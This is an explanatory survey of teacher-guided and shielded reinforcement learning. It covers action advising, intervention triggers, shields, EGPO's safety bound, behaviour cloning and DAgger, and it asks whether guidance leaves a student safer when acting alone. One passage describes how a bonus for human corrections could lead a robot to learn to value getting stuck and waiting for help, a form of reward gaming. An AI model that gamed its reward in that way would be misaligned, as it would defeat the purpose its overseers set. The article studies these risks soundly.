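# Teacher-guided reinforcement learning: correcting actions, transferring policies, and whether guidance alone makes the student safer

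## What is teacher guidance, and what would count as making a student safer?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In teacher-guided reinforcement learning, a *teacher* that already performs the task reasonably well helps a *student* that is still learning. The teacher can be a person, a hand-written controller or a program that has finished its own training. Many researchers call the teacher an "expert", which is slightly misleading because teachers often perform only moderately well. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to a 1959 proposal by John McCarthy for programs that learn from outside advice.

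An agent that learns from scratch needs an enormous number of trials, and in some of them a robot falls or a car crashes. A teacher may reduce both the trials and the accidents. It is much less clear that the student will be safer once the teacher stops guiding it.

### The learning problem

At each time step the student observes a *state* (for a car, the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles), picks an *action* (brake, change lane) and receives a *reward*, a single number. The student's *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numerical *parameters*. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Ordinarily the student is trained only to achieve a high expected return.

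A *value function* estimates the return still to come. The version that matters most here, Q(s, a), estimates the return after taking action a in state s. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, give the standard rule for learning it, known as Q-learning. The student takes action a in state s, receives reward r, lands in state s′, and revises its estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

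The update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. In the simplest version, where the student keeps a table of estimates, only the entry for the recorded action changes, which matters a good deal when a teacher interferes.

A student that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out that its estimates were wrong, so it has to *explore*. The simplest way is to take a random action with some small probability. Exploration also causes much of the danger. García and Fernández note that random exploration can constantly crash a simulated helicopter, and that a student with no outside knowledge has to visit a disastrous state before it can label it disastrous.

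The *behaviour policy* is the policy that chooses the actions executed during training. Without a teacher, it is the student's policy plus some exploration. When a teacher takes control at times, it is a mixture of the student's and teacher's policies. *On-policy* methods learn from experience generated by the student's current policy. *Off-policy* methods can also use experience from other policies, including earlier versions of the student. They usually keep a *replay buffer*, which *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes as a store of data from many successive policies. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the example of a bad exploratory move. An on-policy update passes back the value of that move, while an off-policy update can pass back the value of the best move instead.

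A teacher's actions come from a policy other than the student's. An off-policy student can still learn from them fairly directly, but an on-policy student needs an extra mechanism. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, the teacher and student take turns controlling whole blocks of steps. The ordinary policy update skips the teacher's blocks, so the method adds an imitation term that trains the student to copy the teacher's actions on those blocks.

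### Cost, and the constrained problem

Reward does not reliably measure safety. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student that learned without protection in a small grid world with lava reached a reasonable reward but kept committing safety violations throughout training. Researchers therefore often track a separate number, the *cost*, which in its simplest form is 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise. Some costs are more fine-grained. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a student to change lanes on a highway and assigns a cost whenever the time gap to another vehicle falls below a safe threshold. This student can accumulate cost without touching another car, so a lower cost does not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

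With a cost in hand, one can write the safety requirement into the problem itself. The result is a *constrained Markov decision process*, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call the prevalent formalism of recent years:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

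The student maximises expected return while keeping expected cost at or below a limit d. A common way to solve this is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward, where λ is a weight that rises when expected cost exceeds d and falls when it is below d.

The limit applies to an average, so unless d is zero it permits some accidents, and a policy can satisfy it by being very careful in most runs and causing many accidents in a few. The limit also applies to the finished policy, not to training. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, point out that the best-known methods of this self-adjusting kind do not guarantee safety during training. This is to be expected, because these methods raise the penalty only after the student has broken the limit.

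### Two levels of guidance

*Action-level guidance* changes what the student does at a given moment. The student proposes an action, the teacher may advise against it, block it or replace it, and the environment responds to the action that is executed. An *intervention* occurs when the teacher's action is executed instead of the student's, and the *trigger* is the rule that decides when this happens. A *shield* also works at this level: it is a program that blocks actions that are too dangerous according to a model of the environment. Replacing an action does not by itself change the student's parameters or objective.

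*Policy-level guidance* changes the student itself, for example by starting its network as a copy of the teacher's or by adding a term to its objective that favours similarity to the teacher. The student then acts without correction, so any dangerous action it chooses is carried out.

Affinita and colleagues sort earlier work by whether the teacher provides actions to copy, adds a term to the objective, or controls part of the training runs. The first two are policy-level guidance, and the third is action-level. Many methods combine both levels, including Affinita and colleagues' own. Huang and colleagues let the teacher override actions, shift the student's value estimates towards the teacher's preferences, and reweight the resulting data. They argue that teachers in earlier work often influenced mainly which actions were selected, without fully passing their safety preferences into what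 the student learned.

A similar split appears in language model training. *PIVOT* (2026) separates a teacher's influence on what the student explores from its influence on the learning signal, and argues that a student that learns to continue from a teacher's opening may not have learned to write such an opening itself. The paper studies reasoning and does not measure safety, but in both settings being helped past a hard decision is different from learning to make it.

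García and Fernández's 2015 classification divides safe reinforcement learning into two branches. One changes what the student optimises, as in the constrained problem above. The other keeps the objective the same and changes how the student explores. Teachers appear in this second branch in three ways.

| Route | What the teacher supplies | Level | Weakness noted in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | A starting point for the student's policy or value estimates | Policy | Later exploration can reach states the starting point never covered |
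| Demonstrations | Recorded examples, from which the student derives a policy offline | Policy | The quality of the examples limits the student, and some states have no example |
| Teacher advice | Actions or information during learning, at the student's request or on the teacher's initiative | Mostly action | The warning may come too late, or the teacher may have to watch constantly |

The survey states that the first route, initialisation, is "not sufficient" on its own to prevent accidents during later exploration. It also observes that most methods that change the objective aim for a safe final policy, while most methods that change exploration aim to make exploration itself safe. The exploration group, which includes teacher-guided methods, therefore developed largely around the problem of accidents during learning.

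### Safe with the teacher, safe without

*Training-time safety* is how rarely violations occur while the student learns with the teacher present. *Unaided safety* is how rarely they occur when the student acts without a teacher, shield or other help.

Suppose a student proposes a dangerous action on 2% of steps, the teacher blocks 95% of these, and each one that gets through causes an accident. Over 1,000 steps, the student proposes 20 dangerous actions and the teacher blocks 19, leaving 1 accident instead of the 20 that would happen without the teacher. A teacher that blocks 99% would reduce accidents in training to 0.2 per 1,000 steps, which would look like great progress on a training chart, but the student would still have 20 accidents per 1,000 steps on its own.

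If the student proposes a dangerous action with probability p and the teacher catches a fraction q of these actions, the accident rate is p(1 − q) with the teacher and p without. The student becomes safer only if p falls. We can't estimate p from the number of interventions alone, because a protected student visits different states from an unprotected one. For example, a car whose teacher always brakes early may never have encountered the situations that follow from braking late.

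Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, measured both training-time safety, which they call "learning safety", and unaided safety, which they call "eventual safety". In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task, their teacher reset the student to a safe state whenever it strayed into danger, and switched to a different set of danger zones as the student improved. Students with this teacher failed 1.6 times on average during training, against 1,228.8 times for students without one. The researchers then tested the students alone in the original task. The guided students failed in 10.5% of landings and the unguided ones in 7.9%, so guidance showed no advantage in unaided safety. The small gap between them probably doesn't mean much, since with noisy sensors the order flipped, to 10.5% for guided students and 11.8% for unguided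 ones.

Another result from that experiment is stronger evidence against using training accidents as a proxy for a student's safety without the teacher. Students who spent all of training under a single, tighter set of danger zones had the fewest training failures of any group, 1.0 on average, but the highest failure rate when acting alone, 30.0%. The proposed explanation is that the tight zones kept these students from experiencing large parts of the task.

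Sometimes the teacher can stay with the student permanently, in which case we should judge the safety of the two together. But Wagener and colleagues note that protection may rely on resources that exist only during training, such as heavy online planning. Turchetta and colleagues give the example of motion-capture equipment in a laboratory, which is unavailable when the robot operates elsewhere.

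### Guidance alone, and what a correction teaches

*Guidance alone* means guidance in which the student's objective contains no cost, no constraint and no penalty for interventions. The objective may contain the task's ordinary reward and a term for resembling the teacher. The ordinary reward may include a deduction for crashing, provided the unguided student faces the same deduction.

Under this definition, three of the methods are not guidance alone. Turchetta and colleagues' method limits how often the student may need rescuing, Wagener and colleagues' method penalizes the student for each override, and Huang and colleagues' student learns under a cost limit. Affinita and colleagues' method does count as guidance alone. Although it penalizes use of the teacher, the penalty affects only the parameter that sets the teacher's share of control, not the student's update. Its objective has no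 safety cost, and the study measures learning efficiency and final performance.

The distinction matters because a student may or may not learn from having a dangerous move overruled, depending on what goes into the record. A small made-up case shows how much the record matters.

A robot at the top of a staircase estimates Q = 5 for going forward and Q = 3 for stopping, but going forward would make it fall. The robot proposes going forward, the teacher substitutes stopping, and the robot stays where it is and receives a reward of 0. It then updates its table of estimates with the Q-learning rule, using a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of α = 0.5.

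- If the record shows the *executed* action, the estimate for stopping rises from 3 to 3.75. Repeat this forever and it approaches 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, always short of 5. The estimate for going forward never moves. The robot will propose forward every time, and on the first visit without a teacher it will fall.
- If the record shows the *proposed* action together with the safe outcome, the estimate for going forward slips from 5 to 4.75. This is a markdown for lost time and has nothing to do with the drop. A teacher that carried the robot smoothly down to its goal could even push the estimate up.
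- If the record shows the proposed action, a reward of −1 and the end of the run, the estimate for going forward falls from 5 to 2. That is below the estimate for stopping, after a single correction.

The third kind of record, essentially the one Wagener and colleagues use, is a penalty for an intervention, so it goes beyond guidance alone. An imitation term is another option. It makes the student more likely to stop at the top of these stairs without providing any information about why, so whether the habit carries over to a different staircase depends on how the network generalises.

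A real student has a better chance of learning about danger than the robot in the first case, because a neural network spreads what it learns across similar states and the student may learn from accidents that the teacher fails to prevent. Overrides can also damage learning. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) reports that training gradually diverged under a scheme with hard overrides, and attributes this to abrupt jumps between the student's data and the safe controller's. That result concerns the stability of training, not either kind of safety.

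Turchetta and colleagues give a condition for success. Once the teacher leaves, a student can fail in states where the teacher used to rescue it, or in states where the teacher could not have saved it. If the limits on rescues and on real failures add up to no more than the acceptable failure rate, a student that respects both limits is safe enough without the teacher. This argument does not apply to guidance alone, which sets no limit on rescues.

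### What a fair test needs

To find out whether guidance made a student safer, an experimenter has to compare that student with an unguided one. Both should use the same learning algorithm and reward, and both should get the same number of environment steps, including any the teacher played. Counting episodes instead would be unfair, because an unguided student's episodes tend to end early, in a crash. The experimenter then freezes both policies, removes every form of help, and counts violations in the same set of situations. Turchetta and colleagues did roughly this when they tested their students in the original environment.

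The test should report return alongside violations, since a car can avoid collisions by staying parked. It should include several guided and several unguided students, because results vary between training runs. Repeating the test after more training helps show whether the unguided students were only learning more slowly.

If the guided student also receives a penalty for interventions, the comparison needs another student with the same teacher but no penalty. Otherwise there is no way to tell how much of any improvement came from the teacher and how much from the penalty.

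## How does a teacher correct single actions, and when does it step in?

A correction happens within a single time step. The student proposes an action, and the trigger uses the state, the proposed action or both to determine whether the student's or the teacher's action reaches the environment. The training program then stores a *transition*, which consists of the state, an action, the reward and the next state. If the teacher intervened, the stored action can be either the student's or the teacher's.

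### Advice, takeover and shields

In *action advising*, the teacher recommends an action and the student takes it. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) used teachers that had already learned Pac-Man or Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The teacher could give advice at most 1,000 times in Pac-Man, about half the steps of one well-played game, and 100 times in Mountain Car. The student learned from advised actions as if it had chosen them by luck while exploring. Torrey and Taylor restricted the teacher to suggestions because they wanted methods that might also suit human students, who have limited patience and whose minds a teacher can't inspect.

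The researchers paused training every few games to test the student without advice, so their results describe how it performed on its own. But they measured points and learning speed, not accidents, so the experiment didn't measure the student's safety either during training or when it acted without advice.

In a *human takeover*, a person watches the student and takes the controls, deciding both when to step in and what to do instead. The simplest version is an emergency stop. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) models the person as a function that gives the probability of an intervention for each state and action. This makes proofs easier but assumes that people react to what the student is doing at that moment, while the paper's own experiments also include delayed reactions.

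*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people take over because the robot's latest action is bad. Eight people supervised a simulated robot through three manipulation tasks, over 24 training runs and about 200,000 transitions. The robot's actions at the moment of takeover were hardly worse than its actions at other times. People took over when progress had stalled or reversed over several steps. Their corrections were often mediocre too, with estimated values no higher than those of the actions the fully trained robot would choose in the same states. A human takeover is therefore weak evidence that the last proposed action was dangerous, although a passenger in a car drifting towards a barrier would presumably react faster than someone watching a robot fumble with an object.

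A shield is a program that takes the place of the person watching the student. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds. A *preemptive* shield gives the student a list of allowed actions before it chooses, while a *post-posed* shield checks the action the student has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. In both cases, the designers write down a safety rule and a rough model of the environment, and an algorithm works out in advance which actions could make a violation unavoidable.

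One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and has to stay open for at least three seconds, so 6 litres may enter before the controller can close it. The shield therefore steps in before the tank overflows, by forbidding the controller to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the inflow could reach 4 litres per second, the tank might overflow even with the shield working as designed.

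A preemptive shield blocks unsafe actions before the student chooses, so it has nothing to correct and the student receives no record of a blocked action. A post-posed shield replaces unsafe actions after the student chooses them. It can protect a student that has already finished training, and the student needs no information about the shield. The shield does need a rule for choosing the replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the student rank its actions and the shield take the highest-ranked safe one.

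In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) list other options for the replacement action: a random safe action, the output of a fail-safe controller, or the safe action closest to the proposal, which they call *projection*. They compared replacement, projection and lists of allowed actions on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone. All three kept the system safe, and replacement gave the best performance on average across five learning algorithms. The student had its safety check attached, so these results show safety during training but don't measure how safe the student would be without the check.

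### What sets off an intervention

With a limited budget, the teacher has to decide when advice is worth giving. Torrey and Taylor's baseline, *early advising*, spends the whole budget on the first states the student meets. *Importance advising* saves it for states where the choice of action matters, which they measure with the teacher's own value estimates:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

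The teacher gives advice when the state's importance, I(s), reaches a threshold. *Mistake correcting* also requires that the student's intended action differ from the teacher's, so the student must announce its action in advance. If it can't, the teacher can train a classifier to predict the action, which Torrey and Taylor call *predictive advising*.

Adding conditions on when the teacher advises helped. In Pac-Man, when student and teacher both used the more informative of two descriptions of the game, early advice made no statistically significant difference. Importance advising did help, and mistake correcting helped more. Predictive advising, whose guesses were right 86% of the time, fell between those two. Importance reflects opportunity as well as danger, though, because a chance to eat a ghost for 200 points also widens the gap between the best and worst actions.

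In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) had the teacher learn when to use its advice budget instead of following a fixed rule. They also found that advice quality depends on how much a teacher's results vary relative to their average, so a high average alone does not make a teacher a good adviser.

The student can also request advice when it meets an unfamiliar state or its estimates are uncertain. According to *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020), these triggers generally do better than early or random advice, but a student whose estimates have already settled may ignore a teacher that could still help. Early advising remains hard to beat on small advice budgets, and *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives one reason, which is that consecutive advice can lead the student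 to critical states it would rarely reach by exploring. Using uncertainty as a trigger is a safety problem because a student can be confident and wrong, and then it won't ask for advice.

A more direct approach is to predict the danger. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

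$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

Here c is 1 in a state that violates the safety rule and 0 otherwise. When the estimated risk of the student's proposed action exceeds a threshold, a separate *recovery policy*, trained to reduce this risk, acts instead. The discount γ_risk controls how far ahead the trigger reacts. With γ_risk = 0.8, a crash that is certain to happen in ten steps has an estimated risk of about 0.11. If the threshold is 0.2, the recovery policy takes over seven steps before the crash, which may not leave enough time to brake.

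The critic has to learn to recognize danger, so Thananjeyan and colleagues first train it on recorded violations. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) describes a version with a warm-up stage, during which the critic trains but does not yet trigger any intervention, so it does not protect the student. *SEVI* (2026) also replaces the student's action when the safety critic is too uncertain about it. This seems a sensible precaution, since a low risk estimate is unreliable for an action unlike anything in the data.

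*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) covers situations where every action carries some risk. The shield allows an action if the action's risk, multiplied by a number δ between 0 and 1, is no greater than the risk of the safest action available. With δ = 0.2, the student may take risks of up to 5% when the safest action carries a 1% risk. But if the safest action carries a 20% risk, the same rule blocks nothing, not even an action certain to end in a violation. Jansen and colleagues therefore let δ vary from state to state. Setting it to 1 in a critical state leaves only the safest action.

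A teacher can also step in when the student picks an action that the teacher would be unlikely to choose. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced EGPO, which uses this trigger.

These triggers can give different results for the same proposed action. Suppose a car is closing on a slower one, and the teacher values braking at 10, coasting at 9 and swerving at −40. The teacher would choose these actions with probabilities 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01, and their accident risks are 1%, 2% and 60%. The table shows what happens if the student proposes coasting or swerving; all the numbers are invented.

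| Trigger | Student proposes coasting | Student proposes swerving |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of at least 20 (here 50) | Teacher advises braking | Teacher advises braking |
| Same, if the student's choice differs from the teacher's | Teacher advises braking | Teacher advises braking |
| Student's uncertainty, with a confident student | No intervention | No intervention |
| Probability under the teacher below 0.05 | No intervention | Intervention |
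| Predicted risk above 0.1 | No intervention | Intervention |
| Relative risk with δ = 0.2 | No intervention | Intervention |

The first two triggers would spend part of the budget on a choice that hardly matters. The third would let the accident happen.

With risk-based triggers, whether an action counts as safe also depends on who acts next. Thananjeyan and colleagues train their safety critic on steps taken by both the student and the recovery policy, so it can rate an action as low-risk because the recovery policy would step in later. Jansen and colleagues calculate an action's risk by assuming that the safest possible behaviour follows. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield allows any action after which a violation can still be avoided. An action that passes these tests can still be dangerous if the student has to act alone afterwards.

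Some recent triggers track estimated value over time. *UniIntervene* (2026), for example, intervenes when that value trends downward. A fixed rule can become outdated as the student improves, and a reliable helper can deprive the student of practice. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a scheduler that chooses when to help a robot, which of two automated helpers to use and when to return control. It periodically withholds help for a stretch to find out what the student can do. Humans intervened 0.77% of the time, compared with 54.03% under an earlier method that relied on a human operator. The 0.77% excludes help from the automated helpers, so the student didn't necessarily act alone the rest of the time.

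### EGPO's switch rule and its guarantee

In EGPO, the teacher is a trained driving policy 𝓔, and the trigger compares the student's proposed action a with that policy. If â is the action the car carries out, the switch rule is:

$$\hat a = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \mathcal{E}(a\mid s) \ge \eta \\ a^{E} \sim \mathcal{E}(\cdot\mid s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The *confidence level* η sets how much support the student's action needs from the teacher. The rule produces this behaviour policy:

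$$\hat\pi(a\mid s) = \pi(a\mid s)\,\mathbf{1}[\mathcal{E}(a\mid s)\ge\eta] + \mathcal{E}(a\mid s)\,F(s)$$

F(s) is the probability that the student proposes an action the teacher rejects. The first term covers accepted student actions, and the second covers the teacher's replacements.

The rule treats actions the teacher is unlikely to take as dangerous, so a teacher that always overtakes on the left would reject a safe pass on the right. The rule can also accept dangerous actions. Steering is continuous, so 𝓔(a | s) is a *density*, meaning probability per unit of steering range. A teacher that steered uniformly at random between −1 and 1 would have a density of 0.5 everywhere. This is above the threshold η = 0.05, so the teacher would accept any steering command.

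Peng and colleagues assume that in every state the teacher's chance of an unsafe action is at most ε. Let V̂ be the expected number of failures under the behaviour policy, with later failures discounted by γ. Multiplied out, their Theorem 1 states:

$$\hat V \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\epsilon}{\eta\,(1-\gamma)} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\,K'_\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

K′ is the size of the largest set of actions that the teacher accepts in any state. The proof starts from the teacher's own total risk, which is at most ε/(1 − γ), and adds the extra risk from accepted student actions. The teacher gives every accepted action a density of at least η but fails with probability at most ε, so the set of dangerous accepted actions has size at most ε/η, which gives the second term. The K′ term accounts for accepted actions that cause no immediate accident but lead to a worse state.

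With ε = 0.001, γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K′ = 0.5, the bound for the teacher alone is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 expected discounted failures. For the behaviour policy it is 0.1 + 2 + 4.95 = 7.05, about seventy times as high. A failure on every step would add up to 100 with this discount, so the bound allows the teacher and student together to fail on roughly 7% of steps, even when the teacher alone fails on 0.1%. If each run ended at the first failure, the total could never exceed 1, so the bound of 7.05 would be useless.

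Most of the 7 comes from slack in the proof. The assumption about the teacher covers every state, so we can add up the failures directly. On any step, the student's accepted actions contribute at most 0.02 and the teacher's at most 0.001. Over the discounted future, this gives at most 2.1, with no K′ term.

The proof also has a gap. Deriving the figure of 0.02 requires that the student's density never exceed 1, but a density over continuous actions can. Suppose the dangerous but accepted steering commands fill a strip 0.02 wide. A student that always steers within this strip has a density of 50 there, fails on every step and reaches a total of 100. The theorem therefore needs a cap on the student's density, but its statement omits one.

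The result is much better with a short list of separate actions. A teacher that fails at most 0.1% of the time can't give 5% probability to an action that is sure to fail, so the switch rejects every such action. Only the teacher's replacement actions can then cause failures, and the total stays within 0.1.

Such a guarantee is a worst-case bound under assumptions, not an expected accident rate. It depends mostly on the assumption that the teacher can act almost perfectly safely from any state the student may have steered into, including a skid towards a wall. Raising η tightens the bound but leaves the student fewer decisions, and in Peng and colleagues' tests performance fell as η rose above 0.05.

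The theorem bounds the behaviour policy but not the student acting alone. The student's policy π does not appear in the bound, which stays the same throughout training. If the teacher rejected every proposal, the pair would be exactly as safe as the teacher, even though the student could perform very badly on its own. Peng and colleagues therefore had to turn off the guardian (their name for the teacher and switch together) to test how safe their students were unaided.

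### Three ways to store a corrected step

The training program can store the teacher's action with the outcome it produced, which accurately records what happened. Torrey and Taylor's students learned from advice this way, but it worked well only when their initial value estimates were low. Students with high initial estimates kept trying untested actions before repeating the advised one. Lin and colleagues put assisted steps into two replay buffers, one for all experience and one for demonstrations.

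Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that the student may keep proposing the unsafe action, as in the staircase example. EGPO counters this with an extra term in the value update. In states where the teacher took over, the term lowers the value estimates for actions the student would choose and raises them for the teacher's actions. The student learns which action the teacher preferred in those states, but not what would have happened if the teacher hadn't taken over.

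Teegavarapu and colleagues go further and add a bonus to the reward for the human's corrective actions. Ordinary value learning passes this bonus back to earlier steps, which can raise the estimated value of getting stuck and waiting for help. To prevent this, they keep two value estimates. One includes the bonus and guides the policy, while the other excludes it and supplies the value of future states used to update both.

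Thananjeyan and colleagues prefer to store the student's action with the teacher's outcome. They treat the recovery policy as part of the environment, so the student should learn that proposing to drive off a ledge leads to a controlled stop. *SafeRL-Kit* keeps both actions, using the proposed one to train the student and the executed one to train the recovery policy. It presents this as a way to stop the student from repeating unsafe proposals.

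That probably works when a rescue delays the robot, but not when it leaves the robot in a good position. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that with this kind of record, the best policy may well include unsafe proposals, and that the shield has to stay on after training.

Finally, the program can go beyond guidance and store the *student's action with a penalty*. Alshiekh and colleagues give the rejected action a negative reward, so the student can learn that it is unsafe without ever carrying it out. Such a penalty improved training performance in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, but they measured this with the safety check in place. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so they keep the shield on with this method too.

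Penalizing the student for each intervention also teaches it the trigger's mistakes. Krasowski and colleagues' safety checks can reject safe actions when the model is conservative, and a student penalized for each rejection will learn to avoid those actions. If a human supervisor takes over because progress has stalled, the penalty may apply to an action that wasn't a mistake.

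## How is a teacher's whole policy passed to the student?

Policy-level methods change the student's parameters, so the teacher can influence how the student acts in every state. By contrast, a correction changes one executed action, and the student learns from it only through the data the training program stores. Policy-level methods differ mainly in which states the student trains on and whether it also learns from reward.

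### Cloning, then reinforcement learning

The simplest route is *behaviour cloning*. The teacher performs the task, a program records each state s with the teacher's action a, and the student's network learns to predict the action from the state. If D is the set of recorded pairs, the student maximises:

$$\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

This objective includes no reward, and the student doesn't act during this training. Reinforcement learning then starts from the copied parameters and maximizes the ordinary return. Nothing in this second stage keeps the student's policy close to the copied one.

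A student can quickly lose the head start it gets from cloning. Many algorithms train two networks, an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates values used to train the actor. Cloning supplies an actor but no critic. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) paired an actor that already performed moderately well with a randomly initialised critic and continued training. Performance fell because the critic's meaningless estimates changed the behaviour the actor had learned. A cautious habit copied from a teacher could presumably be lost in the same way.

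Cloning also depends on how much of the task the teacher's examples cover. Affinita and colleagues tested cloning followed by PPO, a standard on-policy algorithm, on a set of grid-world puzzles, measuring return but not safety. It was the fastest method where the examples covered most of the states, but its performance collapsed on three puzzles, including the two largest of one family.

### How copying errors compound

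A cloned student trains on the states its teacher visited, but once it acts, its own actions determine which states it visits. If a cloned driver drifts slightly towards the kerb, where the teacher never drove, it has no example of steering back. Its next action is a guess, which may take it even further from the states it trained on.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. A run lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. In the states the teacher visits, the copy chooses a different action from the teacher at an average rate of ε. The bound follows in three steps:

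1. Until its first mistake, the copy is in the same states as the teacher and pays the same cost.
2. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most Tε.
3. After a mistake the copy could be anywhere, and the rest of the run can cost at most T.

Multiplying the chance by the damage gives the result, where π^E is the teacher's policy:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^{E}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the chance of a mistake is at most 0.1 and the resulting damage is at most 1,000, so the copy's expected damage can exceed its teacher's by up to 100. It reaches that limit only if all the errors come on the first step. If the copy errs equally often throughout the run and never recovers, the expected extra damage is about 48. This still grows quadratically, so doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples it. Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the extra damage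 does grow this way.

The bound contains a square because damage, such as time spent off the road, keeps accumulating after the mistake. If the run ends at the first crash and only the crash counts, the damage in step 3 is at most 1. The bound then shrinks to Tε, which still allows up to 10 extra crashes per 100 runs for a student that agrees with its teacher 99.99% of the time.

### DAgger: labelling the student's own states

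Collecting more of the teacher's runs doesn't fix the problem, because they contain the same states. *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' solution:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the program trains a first copy.
2. The copy acts, and the teacher labels each state it visits with the action the teacher would have taken there.
3. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new copy on everything, and returns to step 2.

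The teacher can also choose some of the actions in step 2, as long as its share of the actions shrinks towards zero over the rounds. The objective is still pure imitation, but now the student imitates the teacher in states the student reaches by itself.

This gives a better bound. Imagine that the student plays the first t steps of a run and the teacher plays the rest. Moving the handover one step later gives the student one more decision, in a state that the student itself has reached. It disagrees with the teacher there with average probability ε. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost *if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards*. Each move of the handover then adds at most uε on average, and it takes T moves to get from a run played entirely by the teacher to one played entirely by the student:

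$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^{E}) + u\,T\varepsilon$$

DAgger's own guarantee adds a constant that does not grow with T. With the same ε and T, and u = 1, its main term is 0.1, compared with 100 for cloning.

The comparison somewhat favors DAgger. The constant may be larger than 0.1, so the two numbers show how the bounds grow and don't predict results on a particular task. The two ε's are also measured on different states. A DAgger student has to match the teacher in all the odd situations it gets into, which is probably harder than matching it on clean demonstrations.

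Most importantly, the better bound depends on *recoverability*, meaning that the teacher can repair a mistake with little loss from any state the student reaches. If that loss is at most 5 units, u is 5 and the main term is 0.5. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 100.

The same condition matters when a run ends at its first crash. Here u is the most that one wrong action can raise the chance of a crash if the teacher acts from then on. If the teacher can almost always prevent a crash after a mistake, with u = 0.01, the bound is 1 extra crash per 1,000 runs. If the teacher cannot recover from some mistakes, such as driving off a ledge, u reaches its maximum of 1 and the bound is 100 extra crashes per 1,000 runs, the same as for cloning.

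In Super Mario Bros., cloned players often got stuck against obstacles because the teacher always jumped well before reaching one and never showed how to get past it from close up. DAgger players got stuck too, but the teacher labelled those states with the action it would take, and the players learned to get out. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, cloned drivers kept falling off the track however many of the teacher's laps they trained on, whereas DAgger's driver stopped falling after 15 rounds. The student steered alone, so this result measures its safety without the teacher's help. It also steered alone while collecting the training data, but the game put the kart back on the track after a fall.

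### Human-gated DAgger: takeovers as training data

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that under plain DAgger a half-trained student controls the car, and a person may have to label actions that never take effect. On a real road, the car can't simply be reset after the student makes a mistake. People also rely on feedback to drive, and a steering wheel that works only some of the time feels laggy, so their labels can get worse.

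In *human-gated DAgger*, a person watches the student drive, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, drives back to safety and returns control. The program records the person's actions only during these takeovers. It adds them to an initial set of demonstrations and trains the next student to imitate everything collected so far.

This method combines the two levels of guidance, because the takeover protects the car now and the retraining changes how the student drives later. The training objective is still imitation, with no penalty for needing a takeover. Danger therefore affects training only through the person's decision about when to step in, which determines what data the student gets. The student sees how to recover from dangerous situations, but nobody labels the actions that led to them, so it has to learn to avoid them mostly from the initial demonstrations. The method also assumes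 a person who can recognise danger and react in time, and Kelly and colleagues consider it unsuitable where that isn't possible.

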